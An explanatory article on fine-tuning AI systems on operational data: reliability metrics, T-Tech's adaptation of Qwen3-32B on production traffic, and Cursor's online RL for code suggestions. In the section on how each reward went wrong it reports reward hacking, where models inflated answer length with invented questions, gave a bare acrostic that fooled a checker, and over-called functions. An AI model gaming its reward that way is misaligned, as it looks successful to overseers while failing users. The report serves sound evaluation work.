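# Does fine-tuning on an operational distribution make AI systems more reliable in deployment?

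## Reliability, real-world inputs and the ways to change a deployed system

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model, called the base model, on a narrower set of data or tasks. The base model has usually learned from a very broad mix of material, while the organisation deploying it needs it to do a much smaller range of things well. Many organisations already have suitable training data in their records of use, such as customers' questions, documents uploaded by staff, and answers people accepted or rejected. Training a system on the kinds of inputs it will receive should make it fail on fewer of them. Whether it does, by how much, and what gets worse in exchange are empirical questions, and the answers differ considerably between deployments.

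*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses a support assistant as a running example. A large language model (a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) reads a customer's account summary and the company's policy documents, answers billing questions, and recommends a human colleague when needed. It cannot make changes to the account. Suppose most of its answers are fine, but some give wrong billing guidance, a few disclose private account information, and occasionally it reports a dispute as resolved when nothing has happened. The operator wants fewer of these failures and must decide whether to train the model on several months of saved conversations.

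### The failure rate depends on who is asking

Showing that training helped requires knowing how often the assistant failed before it. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. The same program can seem reliable to one customer and broken to another, because the second customer keeps using the feature with the bug. In 1993 John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering, gave the remedy its standard form, the "operational profile", which is a complete list of the things a system does in use, each with its probability of occurring. In StickyMinds' *more reliable software faster and cheaper*, he illustrates it with a telephone service called Fone Follower, whose operations include entering a phone number, processing a fax call and auditing a section of the number database.

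The operational distribution of an AI system is the same idea carried over. It consists of the inputs and conditions the system meets in real use, each weighted by how often it occurs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) shows how to make it workable: divide requests into types, chosen so that requests within a type are about equally hard, and estimate each type's share from a usage log. If type *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of traffic and the system fails on it with probability *f*ₖ, the overall failure rate is

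*F* = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ

and the chance that the next request goes well is 1 − *F*. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines the same quantity for classifiers, as the probability that a randomly drawn operational input gets the wrong label.

How reliable an assistant is depends on the mix of tasks it receives as much as on the model. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks resembled the first test and 10% resembled the second, the model would succeed on about 87% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would succeed on about 59%. These mixes are invented, but they show why an operator cannot determine how often its own assistant will fail from a single benchmark score, even an accurate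 one.

Accuracy also depends on how a prompt is written. Zhao cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. A log of how customers actually write therefore contains information that a list of topics leaves out.

### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

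People who give an AI system a recurring job care whether it gets the job right every time, which an average success rate does not measure. If an assistant succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that eight in a row all succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. At 95% per run, it is 66%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes the average success rate over all runs from the fraction of tasks that succeed on every run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also examines whether an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) takes a similar route at a similar cost each time, since a varying route makes auditing harder.

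Real runs are not independent, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. Two assistants can both average 90% and still differ in how often they succeed on eight straight runs of a task. One that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has an eight-run success rate of 43%. One that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a rate of 90%. If difficulty is the only thing that links the runs, every assistant with a 90% average has an eight-run rate in that range.

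Measured systems show strong clustering of this kind. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents passed 19.3% of single repeats and passed all five runs in 13.8% of five-run sequences. If each run had been an independent draw at the average rate, agents would have passed all five about 0.03% of the time.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) provide a larger data set in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, processing a refund or granting an employee access to an application, and ran each model twenty times on each task. A program compared the final state of the database with the correct one. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5%. It passed 241 tasks on all twenty attempts, 106 on none and the other 160 on some. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had similar averages, 58.3% and 57.4%, but their estimated rates of twenty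 successes in twenty attempts were 46.9% and 17.6%. The tasks are synthetic and the simulated customer always cooperates, so these rates may not carry over to a live help desk, but the gap in consistency between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 is still hard to dismiss.

Runs are also linked when earlier turns in a conversation shape later ones, or when separate requests draw on the same stored document or arise from the same outage. One out-of-date policy page can produce a hundred wrong answers in an afternoon. As Zhao points out, 2,000 responses may then carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials, so an operator may need more test cases to detect a given failure.

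When planning fine-tuning, it helps to look at how failures are distributed across tasks before looking at the average failure rate. Failures concentrated in particular tasks often have an identifiable cause, such as a missing rule or a misread form, which training examples can target. If failures are scattered across tasks the model usually gets right, the model already has the ability, and training has to make it more consistent.

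### How fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on inputs paired with good outputs. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes, to make the good outputs more probable. For the support assistant, the pairs might be old billing questions and the replies that experienced staff approved.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores instead of approved replies. The model makes several attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. RL suits jobs where checking an answer is easier than writing one. But it optimises exactly what the score measures, so a model can raise its score without doing the intended task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

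Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of a model's training, next-word prediction, on a large body of text from one field, such as clinical notes or case law. It can teach the model the field's vocabulary and facts, but it does not directly teach the model how to handle a customer.

Any of these can change all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of added weights that engineers train while the base model stays fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights in the base model, a rank-16 adapter has two smaller grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Engineers then train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The operator can also remove the adapter later.

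Researchers often use KL divergence to measure how much training has changed a model's output distribution. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's. Identical distributions give zero. If the base model escalates a certain dispute half the time and the tuned model escalates it nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. RL engineers can subtract a multiple of this number from the reward, so that training favors a departure from the base model only if it gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

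Li and colleagues also trained models on their business tasks, using a separate pool that shared no tasks with the test. RL on 187 tasks, with all weights trainable and no KL penalty, raised the average success of Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, from 51.7% to 60.8%. It improved in all five business areas, including by 4 points in retail and 15 in a bank's internal IT support. LoRA training raised the older Qwen3.6-27B from 32.9% to 53.2%. These are sizeable gains in average success on the kind of work the models had practised. However, the table of twenty-run results covers only the untuned models, and the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Kimi K3 shows that average success is a poor guide to twenty-run results.

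### Why training on real traffic should help, and why it may not

The argument for fine-tuning on operational data is that it weights request types the same way the failure rate does. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the average error over the training examples. If those examples come straight from the logs, each request type counts in proportion to its share of traffic, and those shares are the weights *p*ₖ in the formula for the failure rate.

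Old software data suggest that removing the faults users encounter most often can improve reliability far more than removing rare ones. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each surface roughly once in 5,000 years of running. In Zhao's illustrative calculation, removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2.

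But a lower training error does not necessarily mean fewer failures for users, because it measures how closely the model reproduces the logged answers, and some of those were bad answers that nobody flagged. A model can also improve its score by learning which answer is common. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 1,190 human judgements about the division of resources. Phi-4-14B became significantly more accurate on one group of questions, but only because it switched from mostly answering "No" to always answering "Yes", which was what most people had said. Another model, Gemma-3-27B, lost over 40% in accuracy on questions that asked for a comparison.

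Reinforcement learning also complicates the argument, because practitioners often avoid training on tasks in proportion to how frequently they occur in deployment. Li and colleagues first ran the untuned model and dropped the tasks it almost always failed or almost always passed. Their method learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. Training therefore concentrated on tasks the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, regardless of how common they were in a company's workload.

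Fine-tuning can also cause interference, because the same weights serve every request. An update that improves the reply to a common question can alter the reply to a rare one. Suppose 90% of the support assistant's requests are common and it fails on 5% of them, while the other 10% are rare and it fails on 10% of those. Fine-tuning on logged traffic then lowers the failure rate on common requests to 2% but raises it on rare ones to 25%.

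| Requests | Share of traffic | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Failures per 10,000 requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 5% | 2% | 450 → 180 |
| Rare | 10% | 10% | 25% | 100 → 250 |
| All | 100% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 550 → 430 |

The training has reduced total failures by about a fifth, but rare requests now fail two and a half times as often. It prevented 270 common failures and added 150 rare ones, so it has made things worse overall if a rare failure does more than 1.8 times the harm of a common one. Rare requests are often the serious ones, such as a bereavement or a suspected fraud, so weighting by frequency can give serious failures too little weight.

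Now suppose the operator's test set contains no rare requests. The operator sees failure drop from 5% to 2% and reports a 60% improvement. Model quality is how well the model performs, whether or not anyone has measured it. Here, the model fails on 4.3% of all requests, with a rate of 2% on common requests and 25% on rare ones. Evaluation coverage is the share of the operational distribution, and of its failure types, that testing can detect. Fine-tuning changed model quality, while adding rare requests to the test set would change only evaluation coverage. The model would fail as often as before, but the operator would see the failures on rare requests.

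According to a book from the National Academies Press, a basic principle of statistical testing is that the description of the population must include infrequent and exceptional uses as well as typical ones. Overall accuracy is not enough to measure performance across these uses. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares ways of rebalancing training data on four standard classification data sets. Most of the methods left average accuracy almost the same but changed accuracy on the worst-served group much more.

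A test can miss types of failure as easily as types of request. Li and colleagues reviewed 79,853 failed runs and found that in 67% of them the agent had changed the records, met no explicit error in its last tool response and ended the conversation normally. Someone who graded only the conversation would have counted many of those runs as successes. If the operator then selects "successful" conversations as training examples, failures that the test missed can end up in the training data.

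### Two ways for the world to change

Operators use a model trained on last quarter's traffic to handle next quarter's. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. There are two kinds of shift, and they need different repairs.

The inputs may change while the correct answer to each one stays the same, which statisticians usually call covariate shift. Suppose a new tariff prompts many unusual billing questions, and rare requests grow from 10% to 30% of traffic. The base model would now fail on 6.5% of requests and the fine-tuned one on 8.9%. The ranking has flipped although neither model has changed. The base model becomes the more reliable one once rare requests exceed one in six. An operator can detect this kind of shift from the incoming requests alone. If it has measured the failure rate for each type of request,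 it can also calculate the new overall rate by changing the weights in the formula. This is harder when a new type of request appears, because its failure rate hasn't been measured.

The right answer can also change while the requests stay the same, which is called concept shift. For example, a company might shorten its refund window from 30 days to 14. Customers ask the same questions and the traffic statistics look normal, but replies that give the old window are now wrong. Monitoring the inputs won't reveal this, so someone has to check new answers against the new policy. The logged conversations still contain the old refund window, so more training on them makes the problem worse unless someone corrects the answers first.

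Zhao advises operators to keep separate records of changes to the service, to its use and to how they judge its answers. Each kind of change can invalidate a different part of the evidence.

### What an operator can change, from easiest to hardest to undo

The refund case hardly needs training at all. If the assistant looks up the policy for each conversation, replacing one document may fix it. A control surface is any part of a deployed system that its operator can change, and model weights are only one of them. Reversibility, meaning how quickly and completely the operator can undo a change and its effects, varies a lot between them. Roughly in order:

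1. Decision thresholds and review rules, such as the confidence level below which a human takes over. The operator changes a number and can change it back in seconds.
2. The prompt (the standing instructions in the model's input) and the settings for generating text. Restoring the earlier version is quick if somebody kept it.
3. Filters and permissions. Withdrawing a permission takes effect at once, but a refund that the system has already paid stays paid.
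4. Retrieval, which means fetching documents at the time of a request and placing them in the model's input. Swapping one page is easy. Going back to an earlier state of the whole collection requires a saved copy, and stored answers may circulate for a while.
5. A LoRA adapter. Taking it off brings back the base model exactly, provided that nobody has merged the two.
6. The full set of weights. Nothing can be subtracted here. The operator needs the old version, the machines to run it, and the prompts and thresholds that went with it.

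An operator that rents its model from another company may not have the old weights, in which case it can roll back only to versions the supplier still offers. Even when the old version is available, the operator still has to establish what a rollback would restore and what it would leave in place.

The simple changes near the top of the list can be enough to meet a reliability target. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases, in which an agent reads a patient's record, gives a verdict and states its confidence. A review rule then decides which verdicts go to a clinician. Unaided, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, the system built on GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a human, while the one built on Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Neither needed retraining, but their accuracy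 would not have predicted how much of clinicians' time each required. Any decision to fine-tune should also compare how much review each model needs, because a tuned model that gains a point of accuracy while its confidence scores become less informative could need more human review than the model it replaced.

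## A corporate model trained on its company's own requests

T-Tech, a Moscow company, builds the T-Pro language models. T-Technologies (2024), the group behind the online bank T-Bank, made the first of these models free for any Russian company to use. T-Tech also runs an internal platform where more than 200 applications send requests to language models. Data-residency rules keep those requests on the company's own machines. Each team had picked the model that suited its task, new models arrived every quarter, and nobody could switch off an old model while an application still depended on it.

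In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe adapting one open model, Qwen3-32B, to take over as much of this traffic as possible. Six months after its introduction, the adapted model handled 116 million requests a month, half of the platform's total.

T-Tech also released a version trained the same way but without company data. Comparing the two, training on the company's own requests added an estimated quarter or slightly more of the total improvement on T-Tech's main test. That share depends heavily on which model grades the test, though, and real requests also shaped the version that wasn't trained on them.

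### Finding out what goes wrong

Three annotators sorted 2,500 responses from the platform's logs by their main failure. Classification errors made up 36.0%, formatting errors 21.0%, and other failures to follow instructions, such as using the wrong tone or a forbidden word, 16.9%. Most of the rest were gaps in knowledge (19.0%) or problems with the language of the reply (5.0%).

The annotators often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes as agreement corrected for chance, was 0.62. If two raters agree on a share *p*ₒ of cases and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance, then

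κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

so raters who agree 81% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.62.

T-Tech targeted formatting and instruction-following failures, which together came to 37.9%. Given how often the annotators disagreed, that isn't clearly more than the 36.0% for classification. But formatting and instruction-following failures are easier to train against, because a program can check whether a reply has the required fields or stays under a length limit. T-Tech did no dedicated training on classification errors. To save time and money, it requires the model to answer without reasoning step by step, and Tsymboi and colleagues explain that a wrong label then rarely gives a clean reward signal. This reason is slightly odd, since their own test grades classification requests against verified correct answers.

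They looked separately at function calling, where the model uses another program by naming a function and filling in its arguments. About 12% of requests involve it. Human reviewers found that the model usually chose the right function but failed to fill in the arguments in Russian, and that tool descriptions written in Russian also caused problems.

These percentages add up to 100% and show only the mix of failures, so they don't provide a starting failure rate to compare with a later one.

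### A test that resembles the traffic

A random sample of logged requests would match the traffic almost perfectly but make a repetitive test, because many applications send the same text repeatedly with only a name or number changed. Choosing requests that differ as much as possible removes the repetition, but it fills the test with unusual requests and distorts the mix of applications.

T-Tech's sampler hides numbers, identifiers and long strings, then groups the requests that are nearly identical without them. Each group is a template. Within each template, the sampler picks requests whose filled-in parts differ, and it gives each template a share of the test proportional to the square root of its traffic. If one template accounts for 9,000 of 10,000 requests and ten others account for 100 each, the common template gets only 49% of the test despite having 90% of the traffic.

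This raised the average difference between prompts from 0.653 for a random sample to 0.953, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mix of task types stayed close to that of real traffic, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.015, where 0 means identical distributions. The mix of applications differed more from real traffic, at 0.281, but less than when prompts were picked for variety alone, which gave 0.683.

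Rare requests therefore count for more than their share of traffic in this test, which T-Tech calls the in-house Arena, so its score is not the success rate 1 − *F* from the earlier formula. This weighting is reasonable for a test meant to catch rare failures. To estimate reliability, T-Tech would have to reweight each template's result by its traffic, and the paper doesn't report that estimate.

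The company also built tests of instruction following and function calling from logged requests, but both leave out requests that are hard to grade, so they cover less of the real traffic than one might expect. Only about a third of the sampled requests made it into the instruction-following test, since each had to contain an instruction that a program could reliably check. Annotators dropped about 28% of the function-calling examples. For free-text arguments, such as the body of a message, that test checks only that the model wrote something.

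Reassuringly, the mix of task types barely changed between two separate periods, with no type's share shifting by more than three percentage points. But individual applications come and go much faster, and a new application can bring a new kind of failure within a familiar task type.

### Checking the automated judge against people

People would take far too long to read every answer from every candidate model, so T-Tech used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to grade them. At first, it compared two answers and picked the better one for every type of task. Its agreement with expert annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.62.

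The disagreements depended on the kind of task, so Tsymboi and colleagues changed the grading method for each kind. For classification and information extraction, which make up about 63% of traffic, the judge now compares each answer with a reference answer. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, wrote the references, and annotators accepted 97.7% of the classification references and 85.2% of the extraction ones unchanged. For open-ended tasks, the judge still compares two answers, but with a checklist written for that request. For summaries, grading worked best when the judge read the checklist and then gave a single verdict, which raised kappa from 0.61 to 0.68. For written content, marking every item before giving an overall verdict worked better, raising kappa from 0.49 to 0.79.

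Average agreement rose to 0.85, partly because the judging task became easier. Checking a label against a correct one leaves less room for disagreement than deciding which of two answers is better. Kappa is 0.88 on tasks with reference answers and 0.72 on open-ended ones. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of human raters on its own grading task. Kappas from different tasks are only loosely comparable, but the judge looks noticeably less dependable on open-ended answers than on classifications.

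Tsymboi and colleagues also had the judge compare each pair of open-ended answers in both orders and averaged the verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* found that judges can give almost the same verdicts every time and still strongly favour an answer because of its position, so repeating the comparison in the same order would not have been enough.

### One shared start and three specialists

Training began with a single round of supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of general tasks, instruction following and function calling. About 20% of the general portion consisted of requests from the company's logs, and the rest came from an open collection of Russian instructions. T-Tech kept the employees' requests but replaced the logged replies with new ones written by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. This keeps bad logged answers out of the training data, although the smaller model will learn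 some of the larger one's mistakes.

T-Tech then made three copies of the model and trained each with reinforcement learning for one purpose. The general expert learned from a reward model, a model trained to score the quality of answers. The instruction-following expert learned from programs that check constraints. T-Tech started with 54 handwritten constraints and had a language model expand them into about 43,000. The function-calling expert learned from synthetic conversations involving synthetic tools, in which the correct call was known in advance. Only the general expert's data included company requests.

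| Version | In-house Arena | Russian instruction following | Russian function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| After shared supervised training | 66.00 | 0.787 | 58.18 |
| General expert | 70.73 | 0.773 | 55.59 |
| Instruction-following expert | 64.34 | 0.827 | 59.78 |
| Function-calling expert | 62.69 | 0.784 | 66.73 |
| All three merged | 69.57 | 0.799 | 65.96 |

Each expert improved most on the task it was trained on. But the function-calling expert lost 3.3 points on the in-house Arena, so the company could not choose which expert to deploy based on a single test.

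T-Tech also added in-house preference pairs to the reward model's training data, so that it would reward the answers people at the company prefer. The general expert trained with this reward model scored 68.58 on the in-house Arena, compared with 70.73 using the general reward model, and its average answer grew from 286 tokens (word fragments) to 362. Tsymboi and colleagues suspect that the reward model picked up superficial stylistic habits from the in-house pairs. The pairs clearly did not help here, but the paper gives no error range for either score, so it would be too strong to conclude that in-house preferences do harm.

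### How each reward went wrong

All three experts developed some form of reward hacking. None of it involved live users, whose reactions can cause it too.

The general reward model gave higher rewards to long answers. In trials on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the model learned to make up extra questions and answer those too. To fix this, T-Tech reduced the reward for answers that were long compared with Qwen3-235B's answer to the same prompt, and raised the weight on the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01. On a public Russian test, answers then averaged 1,220 tokens, compared with 2,064 for an earlier preference-based method, and the test score was slightly higher.

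The instruction-following expert gave answers that were too short. In one example, the system's instructions required an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans does. The model wrote the seven letters, one per line, and nothing else. The checking program accepted this as a valid acrostic, so T-Tech added the reward model as a second check. An answer that satisfies the constraints gets a bonus of 1 if its quality score is above the average for Qwen3-235B's answers to the same prompt, and loses 0.5 if it isn't.

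The fix worked well enough to keep, but the final model still improved most on constraints that a program can check. On the company's test, the share of examples in which it met these constraints rose from 0.68 to 0.81. A language model graded how well it followed looser instructions, such as those about tone and role, and that score rose only from 0.52 to 0.58.

The function-calling expert learned to call a function in uncertain cases. This time T-Tech changed the training data rather than the reward, adding cases in which the right tool was missing and the correct response was to say so. In a check at full model size, this raised the score from 78.3 to 88.5 for recognising that no available tool fits.

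### Combining the experts

T-Tech merged the three experts' weights into one model using spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. If *a* and *b* are two models' weights, treated as vectors with an angle Ω between them, SLERP chooses a point on the arc from one to the other:

*w*(*t*) = [sin((1 − *t*)Ω) · *a* + sin(*t*Ω) · *b*] / sin Ω

At *t* = 0 the result is the first model, and at *t* = 1 it is the second. Merging requires no further training. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes the alternative, distillation, which trains a single model to imitate several experts.

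SLERP merges two models at a time, and the order made a large difference. Merging the instruction-following and function-calling experts first, then adding the general expert, gave an average of 68.99 on the in-house Arena. The other two orders gave 65.05 and 65.99. Tsymboi and colleagues found the best order by trying all three, and say they have no general rule for choosing one.

They also tried training a single model on all three rewards at once. A joint run from the shared supervised model scored slightly higher than merging on the in-house Arena (70.27 against 69.57) but much lower on Russian function calling (60.88 against 65.96). A second joint run, which started from the general expert and used 1.7 times the training budget of the first, roughly matched the merged model. So the evidence that merging produces a better model is fairly weak. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task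 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found no statistically detectable difference between the two approaches on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps.

Merging makes maintenance easier because, if tool descriptions change, T-Tech can retrain the function-calling expert and merge again without repeating the other two runs. But engineers can't remove an expert from the merged weights as they can a LoRA adapter, so the company has to keep the separate experts.

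### How much the company's own data added

The table shows results on four tests built from T-Tech's own traffic or documents. SmartSearch measures how well the model answers questions by searching the company's internal wiki.

| In-house test | Base model | Trained without internal data | Trained with internal data | Share of gain achieved without internal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 59.49 | 66.80 | 69.57 | 73% |
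| Instruction following | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 89% |
| Function calling | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 88% |
| SmartSearch | 0.478 | 0.546 | 0.557 | 86% |

On the Arena, the gain was 7.31 points without internal data and another 2.77 with it, for a total of 10.08. Tsymboi and colleagues write in their introduction that this confirms "the recipe, not proprietary data, drives the gains". In their conclusion, they more cautiously credit the recipe with "much of the improvement".

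The internal data was unlikely to have a larger effect on instruction following and function calling, because it was not used in the reinforcement learning for either. It made up a fifth of one part of the training mixture, so the experiment tests the effect of a fairly small amount. About 720 function-calling test examples remained after the annotators' cuts, so a difference of 0.01 there amounts to roughly seven examples.

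The 2.77-point gap on the Arena is larger than the noise T-Tech measured. T-Tech merged five combinations of nearly finished experts in the same way, and their Arena scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. If the version without internal data varies as much, the difference between two such merges has a standard deviation of about 1.09 (0.77 × √2), and the observed gap is about two and a half times that. But five merges give only a rough estimate of the spread, and that estimate leaves out the variation from retraining the experts or drawing a new set of test requests. The deployed model also scored 0.58 above the average of the five merges, so a little of its lead may be luck.

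The choice of judge is a bigger problem. T-Tech had three other language models grade the same saved answers. The deployed version came first under every judge, and both trained versions beat the base model, which Tsymboi and colleagues rightly count in their favour. But the sizes of the gains differ enormously:

| Judge | Gain without internal data | Further gain with internal data | Total gain | Share from internal data |
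|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (main results) | 7.31 | 2.77 | 10.08 | 27% |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.57 | 1.94 | 5.51 | 35% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 2% |

Under the other three judges, the total gain is only about half as large. Internal data account for most of it under Mistral Large 3 but almost none under DeepSeek-V3.1. T-Tech checked only the original judge against human raters, which is some reason to prefer it. But T-Tech also compared merging methods by their scores on this Arena, which may have favoured models that suit this particular judge.

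Adding more judge models cannot settle the question without more human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judge models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, and both gave higher scores than people did. T-Tech's judges are much larger, but they could share biases in the same way. The ablation would be far more convincing if annotators had directly compared a few hundred answers from the versions trained with and without internal data.

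Internal data may also not be the only difference between the two versions. The model card for T-Bank's *T-pro-it-2.1*, the released version, describes a short "polishing" stage after the merge. Tsymboi and colleagues dropped that stage from their final recipe, and in their comparison it lowered the in-house Arena score from 69.57 to 68.10. If the released version was polished and the deployed one wasn't, that could explain up to 1.47 points of the 2.77-point gap.

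### Using real requests to choose what to train

The 7.31-point gain without internal data was still partly due to the company's traffic. T-Tech chose to train instruction following and function calling after studying failures in its logs, and it generated Russian function-calling data after reviewers saw where the arguments in function calls went wrong. People who download the released model benefit from that analysis without seeing the logs. T-Tech did not test a version in which engineers applied the same methods without first looking at the company's failures.

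T-Tech's earlier model is an imperfect substitute. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how the company gave Qwen3-32B a vocabulary better suited to Cyrillic text, trained it on 40 billion tokens of instructions and other material, and then used supervised and preference training on a broad, mostly Russian collection. Without step-by-step reasoning, the resulting model scored 90.36 on a public Russian conversation test, compared with 85.76 for the base model. But on the in-house Arena it scored 57.46, two points below the base model, and its score on in-house instruction following fell from 0.67 to 0.54. It scored below the base model under all four judges, though only slightly under Mistral Large 3.

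So a model can get better at Russian conversation in general and worse at a Russian company's requests. The comparison is imperfect, because T-Pro 2.0 used different training methods and T-Tech had optimised it mainly for step-by-step reasoning. It still suggests that the choice of what to train mattered a good deal, possibly more than the company requests in the training data. "The recipe" is also a poor label for everything other than internal data, since it includes decisions that T-Tech made by reading its own traffic.

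This result would be useful to another company because reviewing 2,500 logged responses takes much less work than building a training pipeline around them, and raises fewer privacy problems than putting employees' requests into a model's weights. T-Tech's study makes a reasonable case for starting with such a review, although it covers only one company, one family of models, and two languages, Russian and English.

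### What is known about its performance in use

None of these scores measures how often the deployed model fails. T-Tech has not published a live failure rate from before or after the change, or the results of an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to two versions of a system. Tsymboi and colleagues explain that many small applications are short-lived and don't get enough traffic for a reliable test. That is a good reason not to test each application separately, but the adapted model handles an average of 45 requests a second, so T-Tech could have randomly assigned requests across many applications and had annotators grade a sample from each version. After the switch, it could also have repeated its review of 2,500 responses and reported how many were acceptable.

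Widespread use is some evidence that the model works, since teams presumably notice when an application stops doing its job. The paper mentions only a "few" teams that switched back, without giving a number. Those teams needed stronger agentic abilities than a model of this size could offer, which fits the adapted model's score of 0.557 on SmartSearch, against 0.669 for Qwen3-235B, a model with about seven times as many parameters. But teams also had a reason to stay that is unrelated to reliability, because the adapted model costs 2.8 to 3.9 times less per token than Qwen3-235B. A team may accept a few more errors at that price.

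On the company's own function-calling test, the adapted model still fails about one example in five. Tsymboi and colleagues advise checking every function call before another program executes it, which protects users even if the next round of training goes badly. Dissatisfied teams may find it harder to switch back as the consolidation succeeds, because T-Tech saves the most when it can shut the old models down.

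## Code editors that train on what users accept and reject

When a code editor suggests a few lines of code, the programmer either presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing. This choice gives the company behind the editor a rough measure of whether the suggestion was good, without the annotators and automated judge that T-Tech needed. The company can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, with training data that comes directly from the operational distribution.

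Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained two models on what users accept and reject. Tab autocompletes code, and Composer is an agent that carries out longer programming tasks on request. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). GitHub trains custom models for its rival product, Copilot, and judges them by measures similar to Cursor's. All the product figures in this section come from the companies that sell the products.

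### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The editor displays the prediction if the model is confident enough. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simple version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

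0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show only suggestions with more than a one-in-four chance of acceptance. Cursor can set any threshold *c* by making the reward 1 − *c* for an accepted suggestion and −*c* for a rejected one. The reward it actually uses is more complicated and also accounts for a suggestion's size.

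Whether 25% is a good threshold depends on how much time a suggestion saves. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work this out for Copilot. Let *v* be the time needed to check a suggestion, *l* any time spent waiting for it, *w* the time needed to write the code by hand, and *e* the time needed to fix up an accepted suggestion. Showing it saves time on average when *p*(*w* − *e*) is greater than *v* + *l*, so the threshold is

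*p*\* = (*v* + *l*) / (*w* − *e*)

Suppose checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, there is no wait, and accepting it replaces 20 seconds of writing with 8 seconds of fixing. Acceptance then saves 12 seconds, so the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. If acceptance saved only 4 seconds, the threshold would be 75%. A single threshold for all suggestions is therefore a compromise. Setting a more precise threshold for each suggestion would be hard, because Mozannar and colleagues could explain only 13% of the variation in checking time from the logs, so they predicted only acceptance.

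### Why the data must come from the current model

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. If π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* when the code is in state *s*, and *R* is the reward, the direction in which to change the weights θ is

∇*J*(θ) = E[∇ log π(*a*|*s*) · *R*(*s*, *a*)]

Positive rewards make an action more likely, and negative rewards make it less likely. The average, E, is over the actions the current model takes. Once training changes the model, data from the previous version no longer gives the right average.

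Suppose the old model offered to rename a variable in half of the cases of a certain kind, and the new model does so in one in twenty. The old logs contain ten times as many renames as the new model would produce, and perhaps no examples of the suggestions it now prefers. Engineers can reweight the old data to correct for this, but the correction gets noisier the more the two models differ. Cursor instead releases each new version to users and collects their reactions to it. Jain says one such step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

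In this simple form of the formula, an action with zero reward, such as making no suggestion, contributes nothing to the update. If Tab stops making suggestions in some situation, Cursor therefore stops learning whether people would have wanted them there, unless Tab occasionally makes one at random.

### Fewer suggestions, but about as many accepted

According to Jain, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Cursor describes its chart of these results as showing "percentage improvement", so both figures are probably relative changes. If so, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

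The table shows how this works out for an assumed starting accept rate of 30%. Cursor did not publish the real rate.

| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
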